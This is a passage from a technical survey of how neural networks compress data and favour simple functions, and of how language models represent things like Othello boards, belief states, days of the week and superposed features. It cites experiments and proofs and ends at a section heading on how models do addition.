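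They chose the logarithm after comparing how well the two curves fitted, so the high correlation is not independent evidence for it. But there is another reason to expect such a curve. A program usually passes its tests only if nearly every token is right, so scores should roughly follow the formula for all-or-nothing scoring, $\text{exact match} \approx e^{-k\ell}$. Under this formula, the logarithm of the score falls in a straight line as the loss $\ell$ rises.

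Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found that language models with a lower loss can score worse on benchmarks. They trained models of 20 to 750 million weights on the same number of tokens from long books, changing only how much preceding text a model could use during training. Benchmark accuracy peaked at about 2,048 tokens, while the loss on a separate set of texts was lowest at about 8,192. As the length increased between these two points, models of every size became better at predicting text and worse at answering questions. The benchmark questions may have been too short to benefit from the longer training texts, and Uzunoglu and colleagues have some evidence for that.

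### From a compressor back to a predictor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Delétang and colleagues also tried turning compressors into predictors. To predict the next byte of a text, they appended each possible byte in turn, measured how many bits it added to the compressed file, and gave a byte that added $b$ bits a weight of $2^{-b}$. The text they generated this way with gzip was gibberish.

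In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass explain part of this failure. Compressed files have a whole number of bits, so the weights can only be powers of 2. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, every prediction is slightly wrong, and the errors add up over the text.

They prove that a better method works if the compressor preserves alphabetical order, meaning that alphabetically earlier texts get earlier codewords. The idea is to feed random bits to the decompressor. A text with a code of length $\ell$ comes out whenever the bits begin with that code, which happens with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The probability of a next token is then a sum over all the texts that continue with that token, usually too many to add one by one. But texts with the same beginning are adjacent in alphabetical order. If the compressor preserves this order, the random strings that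 produce them also form one unbroken range, and a quick search for its two ends gives the sum. The predictor's expected loss on a whole text is at most the compressor's average code length. In the other direction, arithmetic coding turns a predictor into an order-preserving compressor and adds at most two bits.

Without the order condition, a perfect compressor can be useless for prediction. Suppose a program turns a random seed of 1,000 bits into 2,000 bits that no efficient method can distinguish from random ones, and each message consists of these 2,000 bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed and regenerate the rest, so it needs 1,000 bits, the minimum. A predictor has to read the message in order and can do little better than guess each of the first 2,000 bits, so it needs about twice the minimum before it reaches the seed. If the seed came first, the predictor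 could compute everything after it.

This example assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, although nobody has proved it. If they don't, any efficient compressor that comes close to the minimum can be turned into a predictor that is nearly as good.

### Short codes and simple mechanisms

A model that gives the data a short code may still use a complicated mechanism to predict it. The compression rates that leave out the weights, and the correlation with benchmark scores, depend only on $L(D \mid M)$, the length of the data's code given the model. The network that grokked modular addition, for example, fitted its training pairs well both when it had memorized them and later when it used a rule.

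An online code can distinguish these two stages, because a network that only memorises predicts new pairs badly. But the code's length leaves out whatever the receiver can rebuild by running the training program, and a short program can build something very complicated. For example, a 1,000-bit seed and a short program fully describe the 2,000 pseudorandom bits, yet no efficient method can find a pattern in those bits. Similarly, a language model's weights could be described fairly briefly by the program and data that produced them, even if the computation they carry out has no short summary. Evidence that the computation is simple has to come from which functions training tends to produce and from the structure inside trained models.

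## The preference for simple functions

A large network can usually fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, most of them useless on new examples. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave photographs random labels and found that standard networks could memorise the labels. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports that this took not much longer than learning the real labels. Yet the same kinds of network do well on new photographs when trained on real labels, even without weight decay or other regularisation. Their success therefore can't come from an inability to memorise, or from regularisation alone. A possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simpler functions than they could have used.

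### Drawing functions at random

A Boolean function of seven inputs outputs 0 or 1 for each of the $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs. A string of 128 bits can record these outputs, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If a learner sees the outputs for 64 inputs, $2^{64}$ functions still fit. For any other input, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picks one of these functions uniformly at random will therefore get half of the unseen outputs right on average, however regular the target function is.

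Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether networks pick evenly. They used a network with two layers of 40 units that can compute almost all of these functions, set its weights at random up to ten billion times, and recorded which function each setting computed. They did no training. An even draw would practically never produce the same function twice, but some functions came up again and again. The $r$-th most common one had a probability close to

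$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

This formula has no adjustable constants, and it predicts that the most common function comes up in about 1 percent of draws. If it holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten.

All the common functions were simple by Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from the same family of methods as gzip. A standard version cuts the string into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string, and more pieces mean higher complexity. The string 0101010101010101 has three pieces (0, 1 and the rest), because the rest repeats the beginning. The string 0001101001000101 has six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101). The measure is used in place of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general.

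The results agree with an upper limit that holds for many kinds of system:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the measured complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, researchers have found the same pattern in the shapes of RNA and protein molecules and in models of financial markets, so it isn't limited to systems that learn.

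Code lengths explain why there should be such a limit. A program that includes a description of the network could work out how often random weights produce each function, then give $f$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. The program and codeword together specify $f$, so the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ is at most about $-\log_2 P(f) + c$, where $c$ is the program's length, and $P(f)$ is at most about $2^{c-K(f)}$. For example, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* examines a single unit whose seven weights and threshold take up 24 bits. Anyone who knows the design can specify any function the unit computes by giving those 24 bits, but a function that results from a sixteenth of all settings needs only about four bits.

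Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't prove that networks are biased. A network that produced every function equally often would also stay within the limit. The constant $c$ could also easily exceed 128 bits, in which case the limit would rule out nothing for strings this short. Experiments showed the bias in small networks, and the theory makes it less surprising.

### From random weights to trained networks

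Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether this bias affects what networks learn. They used a type of network whose bias weakens as its initial weights are more spread out. They trained one network with a strong bias and one with a weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs until each fitted all 64, then tested both on the rest. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. Both networks did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random, with equal probability, among all the functions that fit the training inputs did no better than guessing.

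The weaker bias was still huge. By the researchers' estimate, it made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. It was nevertheless too weak, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is

$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}$$

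With $a = 1$, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With $a = 0.5$, a function of complexity 100 is $2^{40}$ times less likely than one of complexity 20, but there are $2^{80}$ times as many of them, so random weights will nearly always produce a complex function. Mingard and colleagues found that $P(K)$ was nearly flat for the strongly biased network and rose steeply with complexity for the other.

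An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), uses $P(K)$ to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. The researchers multiplied it by the chance that a function of that complexity fits all $m$ training examples:

$$P(K \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(K)\,\big\langle(1-\varepsilon)^m\big\rangle_K$$

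Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of all inputs that a function gets wrong, and the brackets stand for an average over the five most accurate functions the researchers found at complexity $K$. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs will fit 64 random examples only about 0.1 percent of the time. The predictions matched the main trends in trained networks for several targets and training set sizes. In this small system, the statistics of random weights therefore largely explain which functions training produces. The researchers don't rule out that the training algorithm adds useful biases too.

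They saw a similar pattern in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The networks with a stronger bias did better on new images, but their advantage shrank when the researchers made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels.

### Small weights and short programs

Random weights describe where training starts. Weight decay, which helps to explain grokking, acts throughout training by favouring small weights. Musat proves that for one kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function correspond to the shortest program for it. Every weight in this network is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $F_\theta$ for the function they compute, then

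$$\min_{\theta:\,F_\theta = f}\ \frac{\sum_i |\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p}\ \sim\ \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

With $p = 2$, the sum is the total of the squared weights, as in ordinary weight decay. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. So the smallest sum needed to compute $f$ grows as the length of the shortest program for $f$ divided by the logarithm of that length.

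The proof works in both directions.

1. From a network to a program: every non-zero weight is at least $\delta$ in size, so it adds at least 1 to the left side. A network with $N$ non-zero weights has a description that lists them, using about $\log_2 N$ bits for the position of each. Together with a fixed program that runs such networks, the list is a program for $f$. $K(f)$ is therefore at most about $N\log_2 N$, and $N$ must be at least about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.
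2. From a program to a network: the network stores the program in a large grid of weights, through the choice of which weights are zero. The position of each non-zero weight carries about $\log_2 K(f)$ bits, so about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$ of them are enough. Small additional circuits read the grid and run the program.

For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but it becomes accurate only for much longer programs. At this length, the settings in the proof would put about 376,000 non-zero weights in the grid, though more careful settings would need fewer.

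The network has to be looped, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and gains working space as it runs. Without the loop, a longer computation would need more layers, and usually more weights, even if the program stayed the same length. Fixed precision is necessary because a single small weight with unlimited digits could hold an entire program. The size of the weights would then not limit how much information they contain.

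The theorem is about the smallest weights that compute $f$, and Musat doesn't analyse whether training finds them. No training algorithm could find them in every case, because its results would then give a computable lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity that grew indefinitely, which is provably impossible. Musat also shows that, for tasks of increasing complexity, the best solution under weight decay compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code. But the penalty strength must suit the complexity of the task, which nobody knows in advance.

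The theorem doesn't explain the experiments with random weights either. Musat found that as looped networks with independent random weights get larger, either almost none have a small total weight or almost none produce any output. The theorem also doesn't cover a single pass through an ordinary Transformer, because the number of layers is fixed. But a model that writes a chain of thought reuses its layers in a loop, and Musat expects the result to hold for most looped designs that can run any program.

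### When a better feature pays for itself

The simplest function that predicts fairly well may rely on the wrong feature of the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats learning as choosing the shortest two-part code. If a model takes $L$ bits to describe and leaves $d$ bits per example unexplained, the code for $N$ examples is $L + Nd$ bits long. Suppose a model that uses a crude feature takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example unexplained, while one that uses a better feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The model with the crude feature gives the shorter code when there are fewer than 2,250 examples.

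| Training examples | Cost with the crude feature | Cost with the better feature |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 2,250 | 1,225 bits | 1,225 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | 2,000 bits |

The better feature requires 900 more bits but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it makes up the difference after $900/0.4 = 2{,}250$ examples. A learner that minimised the total number of bits would use the crude feature up to that point and then switch.

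To test this, the researchers trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. They estimated the description length of each feature from how quickly a network learned it when no other feature was informative. Then they trained networks on increasing amounts of the full data and measured how much accuracy dropped when they shuffled one feature across the test images. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had plenty.

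In another version, each image also carried a watermark, a small pattern of pixels that predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did. Using the watermarks meant memorising many patterns, so this feature was more complex. Networks relied on shape at first and on the watermarks once they had enough data. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were gradual, though, because a network can use two features at once.

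This agreement is partly built into the definition of simplicity. A feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples, so we would expect networks trained on few examples to use simple features. But the experiment also shows how a feature's accuracy shifts the switching point. When the researchers made colour less reliable, for instance, the networks stopped using it sooner.

Colour is a misleading shortcut here because its link with the answer can change in new images, while the link with shape stays the same. A photograph classifier can make the same mistake if it recognises water birds by the water behind them. More data helps a network stop using a shortcut that predicts poorly, but it can also lead the network to learn a complicated one, such as the watermarks. In that case, a network trained on less data may do better in new conditions.

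The number of rules in SimpleLogic was a shortcut of the first sort. In ordinary text, plausibility may be a shortcut for judging arguments. Suppose a rule for validity takes 900 more bits to describe than a rule that relies on plausibility, but saves only 0.05 bits per argument because most of the valid arguments people write also have plausible conclusions. The validity rule would then give a shorter total description only after 18,000 arguments. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* suggests that pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed to reach such a point on later tasks, since the model has already learned part of what the more complex feature requires.

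### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

for every string $x$, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. The constant hardly matters for very long strings. But for any particular string, someone can choose a language that makes it simple, for example by adding a one-letter command that prints it.

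The length of a function's description can also differ considerably between ordinary languages. For example, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1 can be written with six "exclusive or" operations, each of which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Written as a list of cases joined by "or", the same function needs 64 cases.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that every prediction method favours outcomes that are simple in some language, because one can define an outcome's complexity as $-\log_2$ of the probability the method gives it. A preference for simplicity therefore explains nothing unless researchers specify how they measure simplicity. Sterkenburg also criticises Mingard and colleagues for linking their results to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and gives shorter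 ones more weight. He sees their finding as a starting point and thinks the useful task is to work out which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

Valle Pérez and colleagues partly answer the objection that the claim is empty. Lempel–Ziv complexity comes from file compression and has nothing to do with networks, so networks could easily have failed to favour functions that score low on it. The common functions also tended to have short Boolean expressions and outputs that seldom changed when an input changed. But these measures don't agree perfectly, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which of them best captures the regularities of the real world.

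A bias that suits some data must also fail on other data. Averaged over all $2^{128}$ targets, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen outputs right, whatever its bias. Mingard and colleagues accept this and argue that real data is structured. Text certainly is, because it compresses well. They also infer from the success of networks that the data can't be too complex, but using that inference to explain the success would be circular. The Boolean experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose the targets and measured their complexity separately.

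The preference may not be permanent either. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people kept preferring simpler explanations even when it put them at a disadvantage, while certain artificial neural networks did not.

### Larger networks and language models

The function that a language model computes is too large to write out in full, as researchers can do for a function of seven inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Studies of larger networks therefore use substitutes for the full function, such as a network's outputs on a sample of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues gave a four-layer image network random weights and estimated the probability of each labelling it produced for a set of 1,000 photographs. More probable labellings tended to be simpler, judged by how rarely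 small changes to a photograph would change its label.

In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of the weights instead. They rounded each weight to a few bits, grouped the bits by position (all the leading bits together, and so on), and cut each group into small blocks. For each block, they looked up an estimate of its complexity in a table compiled from simulations of very small computers. The complexity of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, fell during training and kept falling after the loss had levelled off. In a small image network, complexity rose when the network began to overfit.

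The complexity of a network's weights is an imperfect guide to the complexity of the function they compute. A network with random-looking weights may compute a very simple function, such as one that gives the same output for every input. But a short description of the weights is also a short description of the function, so the fall in the complexity of Pythia-1B's weights lowers an upper limit on the complexity of its function. With a billion weights, that limit is still enormous. The result also comes from a single training run. In a separate test on 100 image networks, the lowest-order bits of the weights were about as complex as random bits.

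The Boolean results are also hard to apply to language models. The predictions of Mingard and colleagues assume that the network fits every training example, but a language model never predicts ordinary text perfectly. They say that their methods work well for functions with discrete outputs, whereas a language model outputs probabilities. They think that simplicity bias plays an important role in models such as GPT-4, but that much recent progress probably comes from other biases. For the role of simplicity, they cite a 2022 study of Transformers by Bhattamishra and colleagues, which also used Boolean functions.

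## How simple the internal representations are

Two networks can compute the same function while organising their activations very differently, so a preference for simple functions isn't enough to show that a network's internal representations are simple. Researchers also mean different things when they call a representation simple, or parsimonious.

Researchers who call a representation simple may mean that the activations vary in only a few dimensions, although a layer can have thousands. They may mean that each property has a linear direction, so that a weighted sum of the activations can read it off. They may also mean that the representation reuses parts. For example, a network that tracks ten colours and ten shapes could store ten patterns for colour and ten for shape, instead of a separate pattern for each of the 100 combinations. Or they may mean that the representation matches the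 process that generated the data, as when a network trained on lists of chess moves represents the board.

A representation doesn't always match the process it represents, use few dimensions, and order values along a single direction all at once. A representation that matches a complicated process will be complicated too. Seven points on a circle need only two dimensions, but no single direction puts all seven in their order around the circle.

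### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known example of an internal representation that matches the process generating the data is the board inside Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an eight-layer Transformer with one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbours. After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

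They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the 27 percent they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on 1.7 percent at the network layer where they did best, so the researchers concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

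To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On boards that no legal game can reach, and that therefore could not have appeared in training, the average was 0.06.

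The network's representation of the board turned out to be linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the current player's discs and the opponent's. On the same network, a linear probe then got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, compared with 75 percent for the old labels. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so recovering the colour takes an "exclusive or" of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. The probe with an extra layer could compute it, which made the representation look more complicated than it was. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the network's moves as reliably as the earlier, more elaborate method, with 0.10 errors on average.

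The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the right set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board, increasingly so as the game went on. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in late games, so the network probably has two overlapping methods. Having both would be less economical than one would expect if the board were simply the best way to compress the games, as Li suggested in Scientific American.

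According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the state of the Othello board even from a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with larger architectures, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and presents the results as more direct evidence that the networks learn the board. But all these networks were trained on Othello moves, which follow one fixed set of rules, while ordinary text has no such uniform source.

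### The geometry of belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but most text leaves the reader unsure about the facts behind it, so a good predictor of such text has to keep track of probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues worked out what the activations of such a predictor should look like, then tested the prediction on small Transformers.

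Their data came from hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states at random and emit a token at each move. One simple example repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Its three hidden states are the places in this pattern, where the next token is a 0, a 1 or random. Suppose an ideal observer knows the pattern but starts reading at an unknown place. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the three places, and each new token $x$ updates it by Bayes' rule:

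$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief state, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, sums the probabilities so that the result can be rescaled to total 1.

At first, each place has probability 1/3. If the observer then sees a 0, it came from the fixed 0 or the random digit. Before the observation, these two cases had probabilities 1/3 and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum gives 2/3 and 1/3. A 1 follows the fixed 0 and a 0 follows the random digit, so the new belief state is 2/3 for "1 next" and 1/3 for "0 next".

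| Tokens seen | Belief: 0 next, 1 next, random next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In three of these rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities for the token after it differ. A network that stored only its prediction of the next token would treat the three cases alike. According to the theory, a network should represent them differently, because the difference affects its predictions of later tokens.

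Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues predicted that a linear map would turn the network's activations into the points for the ideal observer's belief states. In one experiment, the process had three hidden states and these points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers found the same fractal in a two-dimensional plane of the network's 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the method doesn't produce the pattern by itself.

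Another process emitted two random bits and then a bit that was 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-token prediction explained 31 percent. The complete pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

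This is strong evidence that the representations match the generating process, at least in small networks trained on one process each, but weaker evidence that they are simple. They are compact only in their number of dimensions. A process with three hidden states can lead to infinitely many belief states, as in the fractal, because an observer who has to infer the hidden state must distinguish more situations than the process has states.

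### Separate parts in separate dimensions

The number of dimensions could still grow very quickly if the data came from many processes at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes side by side and gave each combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. Nothing in the data revealed that there were five processes. A network could track the probability of every joint state or keep a separate belief state for each process. If process $n$ has $d_n$ latent dimensions, the number of dimensions in which the activations vary is

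$$\text{joint: } \prod_n d_n - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \sum_n (d_n - 1)$$

With five processes of three dimensions each, this comes to 242 for the joint form and 10 for the separate one. In the trained network, 11 dimensions contained 95 percent of the variation, while the joint form would have needed 135. The parts also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Larger networks, with enough room for the joint form, gave similar results. The researchers didn't use weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the compactness.

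Keeping the parts separate loses nothing if the processes are independent once the token is known. To break this condition, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer doesn't know which tokens are random, so its belief states for the five processes become dependent on one another. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions.

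Shai and colleagues conclude that Transformers are biased toward dividing the world into parts, even when this reduces accuracy. Another possible explanation is that networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, which in this experiment were those of the separate processes. Either would explain a compact representation early in training, but only the first implies that the network would represent the parts separately when a joint representation was just as easy to learn.

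*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that influence each other. It reports that Transformers trained on their interactions also develop a separate linear representation of each agent's belief state.

### Belief states in language models

Until 2026, the evidence for belief states came mostly from small networks trained on artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for them in six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without any special training. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q ...") generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes, most of which the researchers had invented for the study.

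Linear probes on the last 5,000 tokens recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Probes trained on shuffled belief states failed. The researchers also altered the activations at the last ten tokens to represent the belief state from a different sequence. Doing this in the last third of the layers moved the model's predictions close to what the new belief state implied, while random belief states had no such effect.

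The evidence has some gaps. The models' predictions were typically only about as good as those of a method that uses the last few tokens. Probes could also recover much of the target belief states from activations on sequences without longer-range structure. A belief state includes the information needed for the next prediction, so altering that information alone may have caused the change in output. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, so it is unclear how common such representations are. Still, the activations contained more information about the belief states than the next prediction could account for, in just the cases the theory predicts.

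*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text that is closer to ordinary language than strings of letters are. Jerpelea generated it with the language model Gemma-2-2B while pushing the model's activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state. The eight states formed a ring, and each lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a Transformer with 110 million weights on about 100 million tokens of this text and compared it with an ideal observer that knew the ring and the effect of each direction.

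A probe recovered the observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. But it reached 0.41 on a control network whose training text used the same eight directions in no particular order, so most of the tracking doesn't depend on having learned the ring. The arrangement of the eight states is better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text from before the first switch so that traces of an earlier state couldn't make the averages for neighbouring states more similar. He then fitted the averages to a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, explaining 38 percent of the variation at one layer, but it was far from the best in the control networks.

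The network therefore arranged unrelated states by how they followed one another in the text. But the ring wasn't visible in the two main directions of variation, and a researcher who didn't already know the order would probably have missed it.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether ordinary language models represent different variables separately. The test documents switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. In ten models, probes could recover the number of sentences since each kind of change, though they worked much better for language than for topic. Removing the plane associated with the language count eliminated 84 percent of what the probe could detect about that count, while removing the topic plane eliminated only 1.6 percent.

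The two planes overlapped much more than unrelated planes would, so the separation is less clean than in the small networks. There is also no evidence that the models use these planes. Moving the activations within the language plane changed the probe's output in 94 percent of cases, but it had no consistent effect on which language the models predicted next.

### Linear directions and their exceptions

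Much of this research looks for linear structure because later layers can use it easily. Each attention head and each unit in a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input. Barez and colleagues distinguish two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form is that directions are the best representation of every concept, and the weak form is that they represent some concepts.

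Good evidence supports the weak form. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a direction that separates true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models. Probes trained on statements about one topic often worked on statements about other topics, and moving the activations along the direction changed whether a model treated a statement as true. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used linear probes on the same family of models to read off the coordinates of places and the dates of historical events and people.

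The model may not use these directions as a map or a calendar. Nearby places tend to appear in similar text, so a model that only learned which names occur together could end up with something like a map. The overlap between the directions for validity and truth also suggests that a direction for truth may represent related properties as well.

Engels and colleagues (2024) found the best-known exception to the strong form. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months as points on another. A single direction can't represent this cycle, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. To work out which day comes two days after Monday, a model can move two-sevenths of the way round the circle from Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing a day's position on the circle changed the answer as expected.

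Supporters of the linear view can reply that the circle lies in a plane, and linear methods can find a plane as easily as a single direction. The circle is also consistent with simple representations, because it takes two dimensions instead of seven separate directions, and adding a given number of days is the same rotation from any starting day. Barez and colleagues list harder cases, including features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several interacting parts of the activations, and treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

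### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model may need to distinguish far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. A later layer can ignore the negative readings by treating them as zero. If A and B are both present with strength 1, they interfere, and the reading along each of their directions falls to 0.5. Storing features this way works best when few are present at once.

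The interference is smaller in high dimensions. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ features of strength 1 are present, a reading along another feature's direction is typically off by about

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

If features point in random directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference when reading one feature is about 0.11 of a feature's strength when 50 others are active, and 0.49 when 1,000 are. A model could store a huge number of features in such a layer, as long as each token activates only a few dozen.

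Superposition makes a representation compact but hard to read. A single unit takes part in many features and may respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't interpret the units one at a time. Many instead use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Barez and colleagues report that such methods have found millions of features, many of them much easier to interpret than single units. But a list of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions contains about four billion numbers, so a representation with few dimensions can still need a very long description.

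Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that units can respond to several concepts even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own, and that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition. Shai and colleagues argue that some of the overlap between directions carries information. In their networks, directions that belong to the same process overlap because the contexts they represent lead to similar predictions, so adding dimensions wouldn't remove the overlap.

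### Do different models converge?

If there is one simplest representation of the world, different models should become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. One reason they gave is that models tend to learn simple functions.

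Researchers compare the activations of two models through the relations between items, because the dimensions of one model have no counterparts in the other. For example, they can take a set of captioned pictures, find the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in an image model and of its caption in a language model, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. With 1,000 items, unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours by chance.

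Other measures compare all the distances at once, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found two faults in how researchers had used them. First, the score two models would get by chance depends on how wide the models are. Second, researchers tend to report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 24-layer models have 576 such pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the best match will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if those models are no more alike.

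After correcting for both, the paper found that most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained significant. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), from the same work, reports that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

A weaker form of the hypothesis therefore remains plausible. The agreement between models is also little evidence that their shared representation is simple, because models trained on much the same text could learn the same complicated way of organising it.

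### Addition by helix or by heuristics

Small networks that grok modular addition treat numbers as angles and add the angles. Two studies of larger language models trained on ordinary text reached apparently conflicting conclusions about how the models add.

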